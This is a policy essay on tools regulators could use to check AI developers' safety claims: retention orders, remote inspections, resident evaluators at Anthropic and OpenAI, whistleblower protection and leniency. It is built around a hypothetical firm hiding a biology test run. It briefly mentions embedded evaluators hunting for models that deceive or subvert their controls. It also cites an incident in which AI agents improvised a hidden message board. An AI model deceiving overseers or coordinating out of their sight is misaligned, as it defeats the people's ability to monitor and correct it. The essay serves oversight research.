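Article 75a(6) of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office order a company to retain all data and documents the Office considers necessary for checking compliance. Officials may enter only premises inside the Union, but the text places no such limit on retention orders, so an order could cover training logs in Oregon. The retention power applies to the same AI systems as the inspection power. The Act's articles on general-purpose models do not appear to contain an equivalent.

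The authority has to trust the company to obey a preservation order. Officials could reduce this problem by also demanding, within a day, a list of the retained files and their hashes, which would expose any later changes. Tolland could still alter a log before making the list, so the order works best when inspectors are already in the building.

The cost of keeping data depends on what officials ask for. Storing 200 checkpoints of two terabytes each, at two cents per gigabyte per month, would cost Tolland $8,000 a month. Privacy can be a bigger problem than cost. In May 2025 a judge in the New York Times case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had deleted. OpenAI objected that this broke its privacy promises to people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. The order ended that autumn. An order about Tolland's biology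 tests would not need to cover customers' conversations.

### The planned reform of competition inspections

The European Commission's *EU antitrust procedural rules (revision)* (2025), a call for evidence on reforming Regulation 1/2003, considers similar powers for competition investigations. The Commission could order companies to preserve information even when it isn't inspecting them. It could also inspect business records wherever they are stored, without having to enter any premises, and summon people to answer questions.

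The consultation drew 75 responses, according to *A New Dawn for Dawn Raids?*, a summary by the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald. Hogan Lovells describes their disagreement over preservation orders. Supporters argued that an order is less intrusive than a raid and makes clear what a company has to keep. Opponents replied that EU case law already requires companies to preserve evidence, and that the threat of fines would make them hoard data that thieves could steal. The opponents have a point about companies that know they are under investigation. But a general duty is little help when a company's software deletes old checkpoints every month and its managers don't know that anyone wants them.

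Respondents worried more about remote inspections. Most thought inspecting outside a company's premises would harm its rights of defence, and they asked for a formal written decision, a clearly defined scope, the presence of lawyers and a complete record of what officials searched. But some respondents expected remote searches to save time and travel, and an inspection that continues at the Commission's offices can cost a company up to €300,000. The Commission explained that a remote inspection would not have to be fully virtual, since company representatives could attend at the Commission's premises.

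On paper, the AI Office can already search remotely, because Article 75a allows "remote or on-site inspections". But the article's rules on permission from a national judge mention only on-site inspections, so companies may demand some other safeguard when officials search from Brussels. Officials would also need an administrator at Tolland to give them a login, and that person could warn colleagues or delete a folder before handing over the password. A small team at the Dublin office could supervise the administrator while experts in Brussels did most of the searching.

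The case for compulsory interviews is weaker. Most respondents told the Commission that companies seldom refuse to make staff available, and sceptics thought written questions worked better. Supporters pointed out that national competition authorities can already compel people to attend interviews. The power would be most useful to an AI regulator after a visit, when officials wanted to question a former employee who no longer had a reason to cooperate.

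The Commission does not appear to have published its overdue proposal. MLex's *EU antitrust review to be published by European Commission in Q3 2026* (2025) reported that the Commission planned to consult the European Parliament on the text late in 2026, but in June Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission revision of EU antitrust procedural rules* still listed the Commission as processing the responses. McCann FitzGerald expected the new rules to take effect in 2028 at the earliest, assuming the proposal was published on schedule.

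### What resident evaluators can see

Since October 2026, six METR employees have had "employee-like access" to Anthropic. They have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and the company encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) says the aim is to close the gap between the evaluators' understanding of Anthropic's systems and the company's own.

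According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the evidence for one earlier review included five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic's staff chose or wrote this material, so the process was close to a document request. An evaluator with a company laptop, by contrast, can search for a document that nobody thought to mention.

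In November, OpenAI announced a more limited programme in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company has agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo studies whether models deceive or undermine the people who control them, Transluce builds tools for understanding AI behaviour, and Goodfire studies the inner workings of models. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI looking for attempts by models to subvert the controls placed on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception.

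NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) notes that the programme looks much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman had promised. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it falls short of the promise, but gives OpenAI credit for choosing credible assessors when nobody was forcing it to. Such limits matter because an evaluator whose agreement with Tolland covered deception but not biology might work in the same building as the 66% run for four months and never see it.

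### Residents compared with inspectors

Resident evaluators know more about AI than most inspectors, and they are on site as events happen. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that nobody could have caught the Hugging Face incident by testing the finished model, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Inspectors who arrived after the release could have read about the agents' improvised message board in old logs, but a resident might have noticed it in May and asked why the test was still running. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, pointed out that access alone isn't enough and that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

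Inspectors are more independent than resident evaluators such as METR. METR takes no payment from Anthropic for this work and no donations from AI companies or their staff, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). Individuals, charities and public bodies fund it. But SE Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke.

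The verdict seems too harsh for Anthropic, since METR has publicly criticised two of its risk reports. The point about revocable access is hard to rebut when a company has something to hide, as Tolland does, because it could end the agreement or never sign one.

Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking, where regulators place resident examiners inside large banks. These examiners work for the government and a bank cannot remove them, but they can still miss a great deal. Employees at the American bank Wells Fargo opened millions of accounts that customers had not asked for. A 2017 review by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the bank's federal regulator, found that its examiners had known in January 2010 of about 700 whistleblower complaints about sales practices and had not followed them up properly. The regulator did not fine the bank over the accounts until 2016. The examiners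 had access, legal authority and hundreds of tips, so they seem to have lacked suspicion, which is easier to maintain during a four-day visit than over several years in a job.

Evaluators may also be unable to publish everything they find. Anthropic has no veto over METR's reports but can require redactions in categories fixed in advance. These include customer data, privileged legal communications and information about its models' architecture, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays, though Apollo Research secured the right to explain the limits on its work. An authority must also protect business secrets when it publishes a decision, but it can act on the secret material in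 the meantime.

Everyone knows a resident evaluator is there, so the company can prepare in ways it cannot for a surprise visit. Managers who wanted to hide the 66% run could discuss it by phone and keep the results in a restricted folder. But they would have to keep this up for months among colleagues whom the company had told to speak freely, and one of them might mention over lunch something that inspectors could miss in a week of questioning.

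Residents could also help target inspections. If Tolland ended its agreement the week after an evaluator asked to see the run registry, the AI Office would have a good reason to look more closely. Developers' contracts should therefore let evaluators tell a regulator why they left. Without that term, an evaluator bound by confidentiality might be able to say only that the project was over.

### Whistleblowers and their protection

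The AI Office opened an online tool for whistleblowers in November 2025. Anyone with a professional connection to a developer can use it to report a suspected breach of the AI Act, in any official EU language and anonymously if they wish. Officials can send questions back to an anonymous sender through an encrypted inbox. These follow-up questions are valuable because the first message seldom contains what inspectors need most, such as the name of a server or the nickname staff use for a failed run.

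Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. They can go to an authority without first complaining inside the company. They need reasonable grounds to believe what they report is true, but they do not have to be right. If the employer dismisses them, it has to prove that it did so for a reason other than the report. The directive also protects people who copy documents as evidence, unless they commit a separate crime to get them. Tolland's researcher could copy a log she was allowed to open, but she should not break into a colleague's account.

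California's SB 53 forbids developers of the most capable models from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, provided they report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

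These rules leave gaps that matter for Tolland. SB 53 would probably cover the researcher who ran the biology test. It probably would not cover the secretary who saw "discussed" changed to "approved", although California's general whistleblower law might help. The AI Office is not on SB 53's list either, so an engineer in California who reported to it would face a risk that a colleague in Dublin would not. METR's staff are not Anthropic's employees, so SB 53 probably does not protect them.

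Legal protection also does little for a whistleblower everyone can identify. Tolland's managers could make the researcher's life unpleasant without dismissing her. Officials can help conceal the source of a tip by basing the inspection decision on public discrepancies where possible, and by requesting a wider range of records than the tip mentions.

Money can also keep people quiet. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms after the report. Such a contract could not lawfully stop someone from reporting a crime, but an engineer with most of her savings in the shares might not want to risk losing them by doing so.

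### What could take the place of leniency

Leniency produces confessions because each cartel member fears that another will confess first. A single developer has no such fear. Suppose Tolland faces a €60 million fine and a 10% chance that officials discover the missing run on their own. The expected fine for hiding it is €6 million, so leniency would tempt Tolland to confess only if it cut the fine by more than 90%.

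Now suppose there is also a 50% chance that somebody else reports the run. The chance of exposure becomes:

**1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, or 55%**

Hiding the run now costs Tolland €33 million on average, so cutting the fine by more than 45% would make confessing cheaper. The calculation leaves out lost sales and lawsuits, which would make confessing less attractive. Tolland's incentive to confess is the same whether the threat of exposure comes from a rival company or one of its own engineers. An authority could therefore create something like the race to confess between cartel members by combining a good whistleblower channel with lower fines for companies that come forward.

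The US Justice Department tried this in 2024 with a policy for companies that received an internal report of certain crimes from an employee. A company could still qualify to avoid prosecution if it told the department within 120 days, even if the employee had already gone to the department. For safety claims, 120 days would be too long, since Tolland could use the time to clean up its logs. An AI regulator could offer the reduction only to companies that reported within a week and handed over a complete, hashed copy of the records.

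Rewards would make the engineer's side of the race more credible. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects when penalties exceed $1 million, which could apply if Tolland had misled its investors. The AI Act offers no reward. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, and 14% elsewhere. Health care differs from other industries in other ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap. Rewards also attract weak and speculative tips, which a small AI Office would have to sort through.

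Ordinary leniency would still work if several developers misled the public together, for example by secretly agreeing to use an easy biology test. In a close precedent, Daimler, BMW and Volkswagen had technology that could clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, and agreed not to compete on it. Daimler told the Commission and paid no fine, while in 2021 the Commission fined the other two a total of €875 million. Outside testers and contractors could also report in return for leniency. If a testing company had helped Tolland to leave out the 66% run, a regulator able to penalise both could offer the tester immunity in exchange for its emails.

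### Which tool suits which claim

The table assumes that the authority has the legal power to use each tool on Tolland.

| Tool | (a) Filtered training data | (b) Biology score below the threshold | (c) Committee approval before launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider's tip | Can name the archive that skipped the filter | Can say how many runs there were and where the logs are | Can say who knew about the 66% run |
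| Preservation order | Keeps manifests, access logs and old checkpoints | Keeps the run registry and discarded runs | Keeps drafts and chats that still exist |
| Surprise visit | Good for copying the manifest before anyone edits it | Best way to find omitted runs | Best way to get version histories and separate accounts from staff |
| Follow-up document request | Can produce a list of every training round and waiver | Can produce a list of tests by all teams | Can establish the committee's rules and membership |
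| Rerun or new test | Can show that the model knows suspiciously much, but not why | Best way to find out whether the test was too easy | No use |
| Resident evaluator | Can check the filter before the next training run starts | Can judge the test and watch the runs | Can follow the decision as it happens, if the developer allows it |
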